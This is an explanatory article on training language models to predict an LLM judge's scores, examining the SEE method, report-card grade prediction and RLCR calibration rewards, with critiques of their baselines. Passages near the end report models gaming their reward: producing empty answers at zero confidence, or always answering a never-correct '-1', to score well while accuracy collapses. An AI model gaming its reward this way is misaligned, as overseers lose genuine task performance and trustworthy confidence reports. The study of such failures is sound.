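# Training language models to predict their judge's scores, and whether the skill transfers to other judges

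## What it means for a model to predict its judge's score

Developers of large language models need a way to tell good replies from bad ones, but many requests, such as one for a wedding speech, have no answer key. Developers therefore often give the request and the reply to a second language model, the judge, which returns a score. In self-prediction, the model that wrote the reply also outputs a prediction of the score the judge will give. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) introduced a training method for this skill, Self-Evaluation Elicitation (SEE), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*. They report that predictions learned from one judge also fit the scores of two others.

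### How a judge scores an answer

A judge is usually a general-purpose model working from a written prompt. In SEE, the judge is OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The prompt contains the conversation, the reply and a guide to five whole-number scores, and GPT-5.4 returns only the five numbers. If people have already rated other replies to the same request, the prompt includes those replies and their ratings as anchors. The software first removes the model's own prediction from the reply, so that GPT-5.4 scores only the answer.

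Scoring one reply at a time is called pointwise scoring. In pairwise ranking, the judge instead reads two replies and picks the better one. Pointwise scores matter when the absolute level counts, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives the example of grading student work against a rubric. Training with them also takes less compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training against a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, because the reward for each reply was its average win rate against the other replies to the same request. SEE-style self-prediction needs a pointwise judge because the model has only its own reply and no other to compare it with.

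Model judges gained credibility when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with one another. They also spread because they are cheap. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models can rate large benchmarks (fixed sets of test requests) on which human raters would cost too much or take too long. His rule of thumb is that model ratings are less noisy than human ratings but more biased.

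The same scores can be used to train a model. When a model answers a mathematics problem, a program can check the result and issue a reward. For an open-ended request, the judge's score serves as the reward, sometimes based on a checklist written for that request. In Lambert's example, a museum curator wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition, and the first item on the checklist is that the reply contains exactly five.

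Calling a judge many times can still be expensive. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025), scoring the answers to three benchmarks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about $500. Training multiplies the number of calls. SEE samples eight replies to each of 2,400 requests, counting repeats, which makes up to 19,200 replies to score. In a finished product, every call to a judge also keeps the user waiting.

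A model that could predict its judge's score could write several drafts and keep the one with the highest predicted score, or decline to answer when it predicts a low one. It could also pass a hard request to a larger model, which is the use *RPRA* (Ashley, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) proposes for small models on phones and laptops. Its models predict a grade of "great", "ok" or "bad" before writing anything. Predicting at that stage can save the computation a poor answer would use, but the model has only the question to go on. In SEE, the model predicts its score after answering, so it can also use the finished text.

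### The five attributes

SEE's five scores come from a dataset that Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, built at the chip company NVIDIA. At least three people rated each reply from 0 to 4 on five attributes:

- Helpfulness is the overall verdict on whether the reply did what the user wanted.
- Correctness covers false statements and also missing facts.
- Coherence is clarity and consistency.
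- Complexity runs from language a child could follow to language only an expert could have written.
- Verbosity is the amount of detail relative to what the request called for.

In one example from the rating guide, a prompt gives a paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. The reply "No" earns 4 each for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 0 each for complexity and verbosity. A second reply, which gives the same answer in a full sentence, earns 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 1 for complexity and 2 for verbosity. Its higher scores on the last two mean only that it is longer and a little more elaborate.

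Better answers should score higher on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which measure merit. Complexity and verbosity describe the answer without measuring its merit. In the original *HelpSteer* (2023), where the attributes come from, users could turn these two up or down. The ratings in the newer dataset support this division. Helpfulness correlates at 0.94 with correctness and 0.50 with coherence, but only 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. Because helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same measurement, predicting all five scores accurately is less impressive than it sounds.

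SEE extends the scale to 0–9. Zhang and colleagues double the human ratings before showing them to the judge, so the anchors are even numbers no higher than 8, while the judge may use any whole number up to 9. The judge's prompt also includes a warning that complexity and verbosity are not targets to maximize.

### Base models and how training changes them

A base model has been through pretraining, in which it learns to continue text from a very large collection, but has not yet been trained to follow instructions. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base is given the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences. SEE starts from two much smaller base models, Qwen3-4B-Base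 and Llama-3-8B-Base, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the text that the model should have produced, and training makes each token of it more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, called rollouts. Each rollout receives a reward, which is a single number for the whole response, and training makes the better-rewarded rollouts more likely. The reward doesn't specify which token was wanted at each position, as the target text in fine-tuning does.

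SEE uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of responses to one request. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Suppose four responses earn 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The mean is 0.6, so training makes the last response more likely and the first two less likely, while the third gives no signal in either direction. Comparing responses within the group removes the need for a second network to estimate the expected reward, and a cap on the size of each update keeps training stable. SEE's reward combines the judge's opinion of the answer with the accuracy of the model's prediction.

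Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce outputs of another model, the teacher. The teacher often supplies whole answers, but in SEE the teacher is the judge, and it supplies only its five numbers, attached to answers the student wrote.

### Quality, agreement, calibration and discrimination

"The model predicts its judge well" can mean several things, and a training method may improve one of them without touching the others.

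Answer quality does not depend on the prediction. In SEE, it is the average of the judge's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9 to give a value between 0 and 1.

Agreement is how close the predicted scores come to the judge's scores. For each answer, SEE takes the gap between prediction and judge on all five attributes, ignoring its direction, and averages the gaps to get the mean absolute error, or MAE. The agreement score is then

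agreement = (1 − MAE/9)²

A perfect prediction scores 1. An average error of one point gives 0.79, two points 0.60, and the largest possible error, nine points, gives 0.

A model is calibrated, in the statistical sense, if the probabilities it gives match how often it is correct. Of the answers it gives a 70% chance of being correct, 70% should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level of confidence. SEE predicts scores without attaching probabilities to them, so its predictions can't be checked for calibration in this sense.

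Discrimination is the ability to tell better answers from worse ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall. A model needs discrimination to choose among its own drafts.

Zhang and colleagues call the agreement score "calibration". Readers may take that to mean a match between confidence and frequency, which the formula does not measure, so "agreement" is the safer word. Agreement can also differ widely from discrimination, the ability to tell better answers from worse ones. For example, suppose a judge scores four answers 2, 3, 5 and 6 on a single attribute. A model that predicts 4 every time cannot tell the answers apart, yet its average agreement is 0.70 and its predictions match the judge's mean exactly. A model that predicts 5, 6, 8 and 9 ranks the answers perfectly, but its agreement is only 0.44 because every prediction is three points too high. The second model would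 be more useful for picking the best of four drafts.

A judge's scores can correlate with a reference standard overall but be much less reliable for choosing between replies to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four replies to each of 5,000 prompts and compared the scores with reference labels. The correlation was 0.47 across all replies, which many teams would accept, but 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Picking the reply GPT-5 scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best reply would have. Most of the variation was between prompts. Some prompts get good replies from every model, so a judge that gives those replies higher scores will correlate with the reference even if it can't identify the best reply to each prompt. Coarse scores also made choosing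 harder, because about two-thirds of the pairs were tied. Landesberg studied the accuracy of judges, but the same problem applies to self-prediction, where a model can agree well with its judge by recognizing easy prompts.

### The AK-47 answer

One of the two cases that Zhang and colleagues print in full shows these quantities changing separately. A user asks what type of rifle an AK-47 is. The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, incorrectly replies that it is a bullpup, a design with the magazine behind the trigger. After SEE training, the model correctly calls it a gas-operated, magazine-fed assault rifle.

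| Answer | Scores | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Predicted | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Base model | Judge | 2 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| After SEE | Predicted | 8 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| After SEE | Judge | 8 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |

For the base model, the gaps are 6, 7, 0, 2 and 2, with an average of 3.4, and the agreement score is about 0.39. After training, the gaps are 0, 1, 1, 0 and 2, with an average of 0.8, and the agreement score is about 0.83. Answer quality rises from 0.41 to 0.96.

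Zhang and colleagues rightly present the case as the correction of a confident error, but only one of the five predicted scores changed, and by only one point. If the trained model had kept the base model's prediction of 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 alongside its new answer, agreement would still have reached 0.79. Nearly all of the gain came from the new answer, which deserved the 8s when the old one had not. This case suggests that the model learned more about rifles, or at least about answering questions on them, than about its judge.

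In their other example, the model did get better at predicting. A user of the flashcard program Anki reports that its browser window shuts down on opening. The base model suggests clearing cookies and disabling browser extensions, which is advice for a web browser, and predicts scores of 8, 8, 8, 2, 2, the same as for the rifle. The judge gives 2, 2, 8, 2, 4. The trained model gives a mediocre answer and predicts mediocre scores of 5, 5, 7, 4, 6, while the judge gives 5, 4, 8, 3, 7. Agreement rises from 0.47 to 0.83. It would have reached only 0.51 if the old prediction had been kept for the new answer, so most of the gain came from the new prediction. Two hand-picked examples cannot show which pattern is more common, and an average agreement score does not separate them.

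A model trained on GPT-5.4's scores may have learned that judge's habits, such as how harshly it scores vague answers or how much detail it counts as verbose. Its predictions should then match another judge's scores less well. Or it may have learned to recognize features that judges in general reward, whether or not those features amount to real quality, in which case its predictions should mostly hold for other judges. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score the same models' answers, and they argue for "a transferable notion of quality". But even a model that always predicts 8 will agree better with any competent judge as its answers improve toward an 8. Testing whether the skill itself transfers therefore requires separating what the model has learned about judges from what it has learned about answering.

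## How well models predict their judge before being trained to

Zhang and colleagues first measured a model with no training in self-prediction. This measurement is the baseline for any gain from SEE, and it supports their main theoretical claim that a base model can already predict a judge and that training only brings out this ability.

Qwen3-4B-Base received a prompt to write an answer and then five whole numbers from 0 to 9, one for each attribute. The prompt defines each attribute in a line and includes a few examples of the format (few-shot prompting). GPT-5.4 then scored the answers. The requests came from the validation part of HelpSteer2 and from three public benchmarks of open-ended requests: AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard v2.0 and WildBench v2. Zhang and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B-Base on the same four sets.

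| Benchmark | Qwen: answer quality | Qwen: agreement | Llama: answer quality | Llama: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 0.788 | 0.702 | 0.581 | 0.580 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.644 | 0.632 | 0.457 | 0.501 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.568 | 0.517 | 0.327 | 0.380 |
| WildBench | 0.560 | 0.504 | 0.328 | 0.369 |

An agreement score of 0.632 means Qwen missed the judge's score by roughly 1.8 points per attribute. On WildBench, Qwen missed by about 2.6 points and Llama by about 3.5.

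A second measurement uses the probability the model assigns to each of the ten digits when it is about to write a score. Zhang and colleagues count a hit if the judge's digit is among the model's five most likely. Qwen's hit rate was 77% on HelpSteer2, 86% on AlpacaEval and 67% on both Arena-Hard and WildBench. Picking five digits at random would give a hit rate of 50%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that Qwen predicts the judge "well above random guessing", though they grant that its predictions are noisy and often overconfident. They state what guessing would score for top-five accuracy but not for agreement, and the missing comparison matters. The averages also leave out every response that didn't give the five scores in the required format. An untrained model probably makes that mistake more often than a trained one, and they do not report how many responses they dropped.

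### What guessing would earn

A model that picks digits at random earns between 0.44 and 0.53 on average when the judge's scores lie between 2 and 7. If the judge gives a 5, the ten possible guesses miss by 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, an average of 2.5, and the formula gives (1 − 2.5/9)² = 0.52. The expected value for five random digits against five 5s is 0.53, because the score is squared for each answer before averaging, so lucky draws gain slightly more than unlucky ones lose. If the judge gives a 7, the guesses miss by 3.1 points on average, and the same steps give 0.43 and then 0.44. A judge's 4 gives the same results as a 5, and a 2 gives the same results as a 7.

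Qwen's results on Arena-Hard and WildBench, 0.517 and 0.504, fall inside that range. Real scores spread out around their average, which pulls random guessing towards the lower end of the range, so Qwen probably beat random digits on both, but only by a small margin. The margin is wide on HelpSteer2 and AlpacaEval. On HelpSteer2, random guessing would get about 0.44, compared with Qwen's 0.632. This estimate uses the means and standard deviations that Wang and colleagues published for the human ratings, doubled to fit SEE's scale.

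Untrained Llama did worse. On Arena-Hard and WildBench, where its agreement with the judge was 0.380 and 0.369, it probably agreed less than random digits would have. Random digits would fall that low only if nearly all of the judge's scores were as extreme as 1 or 8.

Random digits are also a weak opponent. A better one is a constant predictor, which gives the same five scores to every answer. It knows nothing about any particular answer, but it can know that coherence scores tend to be high and complexity scores tend to be low. The best constant for each attribute is the median, the middle value of the judge's scores. Its average miss can never exceed the standard deviation, which allows an estimate from Wang and colleagues' figures:

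| Attribute | Mean human rating, doubled | Standard deviation, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Correctness | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Coherence | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Complexity | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Verbosity | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The five standard deviations average 1.86, so the constant predictor would earn at least (1 − 1.86/9)² = 0.63, close to Qwen's 0.632. The constant predictor would probably earn more, since the average miss is usually smaller than the standard deviation. For a bell-shaped distribution it is about a fifth smaller, so the constant predictor would earn 0.70.

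This estimate uses people's ratings of other models' answers, but the right figures would be GPT-5.4's scores of Qwen's answers. Those scores may be more spread out, in which case a fixed guess would do worse than estimated. Still, the available numbers give no reason to think that untrained Qwen beats a fixed guess on HelpSteer2.

### Signs of a fixed guess

Qwen may have been making nearly the same guess every time. In both cases that Zhang and colleagues print, one about a rifle and one about a flashcard program, it predicted 8 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for complexity and verbosity. Two cases are weak evidence, but the average scores can be compared with what a fixed guess would get. Suppose Qwen always predicted those numbers, the judge never gave more than 8 for the first three attributes, and Qwen missed the other two by two points each, as it did in three of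 the four comparisons in the printed cases. The agreement score can then be calculated from the quality column. It would be about 0.72 on AlpacaEval, 0.52 on Arena-Hard and 0.51 on WildBench, against measured values of 0.70, 0.52 and 0.50. On HelpSteer2 it would be 0.58, a little below the 0.63 that Qwen achieved. The two-point miss is an assumption, and a different one would fit the measured values less well.

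The first table shows the same thing without any assumption. Across both models and all four benchmarks, agreement falls as answer quality falls, except between two Llama results whose quality differs by 0.001. A model that predicts high scores for all its answers would produce this pattern. Zhang and colleagues also report that the base model's predictions were better for middling judge scores than for very low or very high ones. Predictions that hardly vary would also produce this result.

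Qwen may have copied the 8s and 2s from the few-shot examples in its prompt. A human rating of 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 becomes 8, 8, 8, 2, 2 when doubled, and the examples may have contained scores like these. The paper gives the rest of the prompt but leaves a placeholder where the examples go, so a reader can't rule this out.

Top-five accuracy has a similar weakness. The 50% floor assumes that the judge uses all ten digits equally often, and no judge does. A model that ranked the digits from most to least common, and used that ranking for every answer, would have the judge's score in its top five more than half the time. A separate ranking for each attribute would do better. For verbosity, for instance, the mean and standard deviation of the doubled human ratings imply that at least 85% of them are 2, 4 or 6. Doubled ratings are also always even, so a list of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 would contain every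 one of them. GPT-5.4 can give odd scores, but its HelpSteer2 anchors were all even. In the two printed cases, which come from AlpacaEval, nine of the ten scores it gave the base model's answers were also even. An accuracy of 77% is therefore much less impressive than it looks against a 50% floor.

A simple control would be to shuffle Qwen's predictions, so that each is compared with the judge's scores for a different answer, and recalculate agreement. The drop in agreement would show how much the predictions depended on the individual answers. If agreement barely changed, the predictions reflected only which scores are typical. Zhang and colleagues report neither this test nor the correlation between predicted and actual scores.

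### Predicting a grade before answering

Ashley and colleagues tested more models on a harder version of the task. Eleven models, from MobileLLM with 0.9 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT OSS with 120 billion, read a question and predicted in one word how a judge would grade the answer they had yet to write. The questions came from five datasets:

- MedQA has questions from medical board exams.
- LongFact asks for factual information on topics such as history and accounting.
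- AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition.
- MMLU-Pro covers undergraduate exams in many subjects.
- SciCode asks for scientific computer code.

The judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, graded answers on six criteria: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, instruction following and formatting. An answer had to meet the top standard on all six to earn "great", and a "bad" on any one made the whole grade "bad". The judge also received any reference answer the dataset contained.

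The judge read all the models' answers to a question together, because its grades differed less between models when it graded the answers one at a time. A model's grade could therefore depend on ten other answers that the model never saw, which limits how well it can predict the grade.

Without further help, the smaller models typically did no better than guessing randomly among the three grades, and some did worse. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before replying, often did better, but results varied greatly between datasets. Ashley and colleagues conclude that large models can predict the judge's grades moderately well.

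One of the eleven models, Llama 3.3 70B, was also the judge, so it predicted the grades it would give its own answers. On LongFact, its prediction accuracy later rose by 0.67 when it received extra information. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so it had started at 0.33 or below, no better than guessing among three grades. On MedQA, it had started at 0.41 or below. Evidently, being the judge didn't ensure that the model could predict its own grades well, at least before the answer existed.

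### Report cards and fine-tuning

Ashley and colleagues call the extra information a report card. It describes each dataset in a sentence or so and gives the model's most common grade on it. For MMLU-Pro, it also lists the most common grade in each of thirteen subject categories. It leaves out how often the other grades occurred and which questions the model answered badly.

They also fine-tuned the four smallest models. They took the original prompts, replaced each model's prediction with the grade it had received, and trained the model to output that one word. The table shows how much each method changed accuracy from the unaided model's, where +0.50 means a rise of 50 percentage points.

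| Model | | MedQA | LongFact | AIME | MMLU-Pro | SciCode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileLLM 0.9B | Commonest grade | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | |
| | Report card | −0.10 | +0.27 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| | Fine-tuning | −0.09 | +0.19 | +0.23 | −0.07 | −0.33 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Commonest grade | bad | ok | bad | bad | bad | |
| | Report card | +0.28 | +0.12 | +0.91 | +0.55 | +0.90 | +0.55 |
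| | Fine-tuning | +0.46 | +0.19 | +0.66 | +0.64 | +0.65 | +0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Commonest grade | great | great | bad | bad | bad | |
| | Report card | −0.01 | −0.12 | +0.35 | +0.24 | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| | Fine-tuning | +0.10 | +0.41 | +0.35 | +0.37 | −0.02 | +0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Commonest grade | great | ok | bad | great | bad | |
| | Report card | +0.22 | −0.05 | −0.22 | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
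| | Fine-tuning | +0.09 | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.13 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

Ashley and colleagues report mean improvements of up to 55% with report cards and 52% with fine-tuning, both for Llama 3.2 1B. Report cards worked about as well as fine-tuning for that model, but less well for the other three fine-tuned models. Among the seven larger models, which were given only report cards, Llama 3.3 70B gained 0.37 on average, while changes for the other six ranged from −0.01 to +0.15.

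Some of the changes are based on very few questions. Ashley and colleagues measured the unaided models on three-quarters of each dataset (22 questions for AIME) and the other two methods on the remaining quarter (8 questions for AIME). Llama 3.2 1B's gain of 0.91 is possible only if it made 2 correct predictions out of 22 unaided and 8 out of 8 with the report card. The card listed the model's competition mathematics as "bad", so if the judge graded all eight answers "bad", the model could have gotten a perfect score by repeating that word.

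### How much of the gain is base rates

A base rate is how often something happens overall, such as how often a model's answers in mathematics earn a "bad". If 80% of them do, predicting "bad" every time is 80% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing randomly among three grades. This 47-point gain requires no knowledge of which questions the model will get right.

A report card gives a model little besides base rates. To use it, the model has to recognize which dataset a question resembles and copy that dataset's grade. Ashley and colleagues describe the process similarly and note that fine-tuned predictions were strongest for the smaller models, whose grades were the most concentrated. They also found that grades on MMLU-Pro varied more between models than between subjects, so a model's general level was more useful for predicting its grade than the question's topic.

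Fine-tuning could teach the same base rates, because the training and test questions came from the same five datasets. Its advantage for three of the models may mean that it taught them something about individual questions, or only that small models learn a grade more reliably from training than from a long prompt. MobileLLM's report card listed "bad" for all five datasets, yet its accuracy fell on four of them, so it was not copying the card consistently. A comparison with a rule that always gives the dataset's most common grade would separate these explanations, but Ashley and colleagues compare their models with random guessing.

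In one experiment, Ashley and colleagues reversed the judge's rubric so that inaccurate and irrelevant answers earned the best grades. Most models still predicted the grades better than chance on most datasets. They take this as a sign that the models also draw on an understanding of themselves or of how hard the questions are. But the prompt still included report cards, and a model can beat random guessing with base rates alone.

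Base rates are useful in practice. A small model that reliably predicts that it will fail at competition mathematics can pass those questions on, but it can't pick out the few it would have solved.

### Whether good answerers make good judges

Predicting a judge's score after answering is close to judging the answer directly. A capable base model should therefore already have much of the skill if models that answer well also judge well, but recent work gives only limited support for that premise.

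In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models mark answers from three weaker models as correct or incorrect, across 21 tasks. At first, a model's ability to answer a question seemed closely linked to its ability to judge other models' answers to it. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 405B's F1 score as a judge was 89 out of 100 on questions it could answer itself and 33 on questions it could not. F1 combines the share of answers marked correct that were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge identified.

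Most of the gap came from the answers being judged. Questions that a strong model gets right tend to be easy, so weaker models usually get them right too. The judges also tended to approve answers, on average marking between 11 and 22 percentage points more of them correct than were. A judge that approves every answer has an F1 of 89 when 80% of the answers are correct and 33 when 20% are. After looking at individual questions, Lin and colleagues conclude that answering and judging are only weakly correlated.

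They raised the correlation by an average of 0.35 by having the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference. SEE's model also answers first, but that answer is the one being judged. If the model believes that an AK-47 is a bullpup, comparing the answer with that belief will not expose the mistake.

*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) compared models' skill at judging safety with their general knowledge and with how safely they behaved themselves, and found that neither consistently predicted it across three sets of judging tasks. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges. On two benchmarks, the scores from Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3-0.6B had rank correlations below 0.08 with the reference scores (0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). On one of those benchmarks, the scores from Phi-4-Reasoning, a larger reasoning model, had a rank correlation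 of 0.57 with the scores of large models.

Llama 3.2 1B is also the model that gained most from Ashley and colleagues' report cards. A model with almost no ability to score answers as larger models do could still become much better at predicting its grades, as would be possible using base rates.

### Elicited or acquired

Zhang and colleagues argue that training draws out a self-prediction skill the model already has. Qwen can predict the judge before being trained to, and SEE improves its predictions using only 160 different requests, which they consider unlikely to teach a new skill. They conclude that the model must have learned it in pretraining. They describe judging quality as "largely a readout problem", meaning that the information is already inside the model and training makes it available.

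Earlier studies make the claim plausible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that base models can estimate to some extent whether their own answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which about a thousand examples recovered most of the quality of large-scale instruction tuning, and work in which reinforcement learning made existing behavior more likely without extending what the model could do. These studies concern correctness, general instruction following and reasoning, and none of them measured whether a model can predict another model's scores for open-ended answers.

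The small number of requests is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-5.4 gave up to 96,000 separate scores, five for each of up to 19,200 replies. But even a few dozen scored answers are enough to estimate its typical score for each attribute, and a model that learned only those five numbers could raise its agreement with GPT-5.4 considerably. Learning them would not make the model better at judging answers, but it would be new knowledge, because Qwen could not have learned from pretraining how GPT-5.4 uses this particular 0–9 scale.

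The baselines don't refute the claim, however. A model that ranks answers perfectly but makes every prediction three points too high still scores only 0.44, about the same as random digits. Untrained Qwen and Llama could likewise be able to rank answers without this showing in their agreement scores, and a little training on the judge's scale would then reveal the ability.

Qwen's raw predictions beat random digits clearly on two benchmarks and narrowly on the other two, but this doesn't show that it could tell its better answers from its worse ones. One could test that by having the base model write several answers to the same request and predict a score for each, then checking whether the judge ranks them in the same order. A model that predicted the same score every time would fail this test, even if it had learned which scores the judge usually gives.

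## Rewarding the answer and the prediction together

SEE's reward closely resembles the one in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which is designed for questions with known answers. In that paper's method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), a model answers a question, states how likely the answer is to be correct, and receives a single reward that depends on both. Damani and colleagues prove that the goals of answering correctly and stating an accurate probability don't conflict. SEE keeps the overall design but changes the parts that the proof relies on.

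### Honest confidence on checkable questions

The usual reward for a checkable question is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer costs no more than declining to answer, so guessing always pays. RLCR subtracts a penalty for misplaced confidence:

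reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 or 0, and confidence is a number from 0 to 1 that the model writes after its answer. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 0.5, a correct answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one earns −0.25.

The squared penalty is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. To see why, suppose an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q. The expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p − 2pq + q². Subtracting it from the expected correctness, p, leaves 2pq − q², or

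expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model receives the highest average reward, p², when it reports its true chance of being correct. Because p² rises with p, the model also receives more for choosing an answer that is more likely to be correct. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the average reward is 0.49 if the model reports 70% confidence and 0.40 if it claims to be certain. For an answer with a 40% chance, the average reward is at most 0.16.

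The reward for correctness is essential. With the penalty alone, an honest model's expected score is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is sure to be right or sure to be wrong. Damani and colleagues used only the penalty to train a model that RLVR had already brought to 63% accuracy. The model soon produced empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated but reduced its accuracy to zero.

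### Why the log score breaks the guarantee

The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at a confidence of 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999. It has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

Honest confidence is still the best policy under the log score, but a likelier answer no longer always earns more:

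| Chance that the answer is correct | Expected reward with Brier penalty | Expected reward with log penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

With the log penalty, any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct earns less on average than a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The problem arises when an answer is unexpectedly correct, because the penalty can then exceed the reward for being correct. At a confidence of 0.01, a correct answer earns 1 − 4.6 = −3.6, while a wrong one loses only 0.01.

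The condition in Damani and colleagues' proof is that, at every level of confidence, the penalty for a correct answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the bonus for being correct. With the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2q, which never exceeds 1, so RLCR's bonus of 1 is just large enough. If the bonus were 0.5, the expected reward would be p² − p/2, and an answer with a 40% chance of being correct would have a lower expected reward than one certain to be wrong. The guarantee therefore depends on how the bonus and penalty are weighted, as well as on the scoring rule.

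Damani and colleagues tested the log score on a toy task. The model saw between zero and five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. Even a good prediction on this task is usually unlikely to be right. The prompt allowed the model to answer −1, which was never correct, with a confidence of 0. The model trained with the Brier score reached 34.4% accuracy, with stated confidence close to its actual success rate. The model trained with the log score answered −1 nearly every time, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

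The collapse did not occur on a realistic question-answering task, where the log version reached 59.5% accuracy and the Brier version 62.1%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the collapse depends on the data and the size of the model. The toy prompt also included a description of the loophole, which a model would otherwise have to discover by trial and error.

### How RLCR changed accuracy and confidence

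The realistic task was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs hidden among irrelevant ones. For training, Damani and colleagues removed one of the two key paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the text was often not enough to determine the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 of these questions using GRPO with 32 responses per question. They tested it on questions with both paragraphs present and on six datasets it had not trained on, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

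They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. They measured discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence does not separate correct answers from wrong ones.

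| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Six unfamiliar datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR plus a second model trained to predict correctness | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

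The model trained with RLVR reported full confidence in almost every answer. At its levels of accuracy, a model that always reported 100% confidence would have calibration errors of 0.37 and 0.46, which are exactly the errors in the table. RLCR cut the error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

A model that stated 62% confidence every time would also have had a calibration error near zero on HotpotQA, so RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 is the evidence that it tended to be more confident when it was right. The average Brier score fell from 0.37 with RLVR to 0.21 with RLCR, while the best fixed confidence would have scored about 0.24. Most of the improvement therefore came from correcting the general level of confidence, and the rest came from telling correct answers from wrong ones.

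On the unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's average calibration error was 0.21, which is less than half of RLVR's and about half of the base model's, but still large. The error varied widely by dataset. It was 0.06 on TriviaQA, 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, and 0.34 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The model answered only 12% of SimpleQA correctly, so its error there must be mostly overconfidence, while its 91% accuracy on CommonsenseQA means the error there must be mostly underconfidence. The model was more confident on CommonsenseQA than on SimpleQA, but the difference in confidence was too small to match the difference in accuracy.

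On CommonsenseQA, RLVR had a calibration error of 0.09, lower than RLCR's. Damani and colleagues attribute this to coincidence, because a model that is always nearly certain looks well calibrated on tasks where it is nearly always right. The base model's error was lower still and rounds to 0.00.

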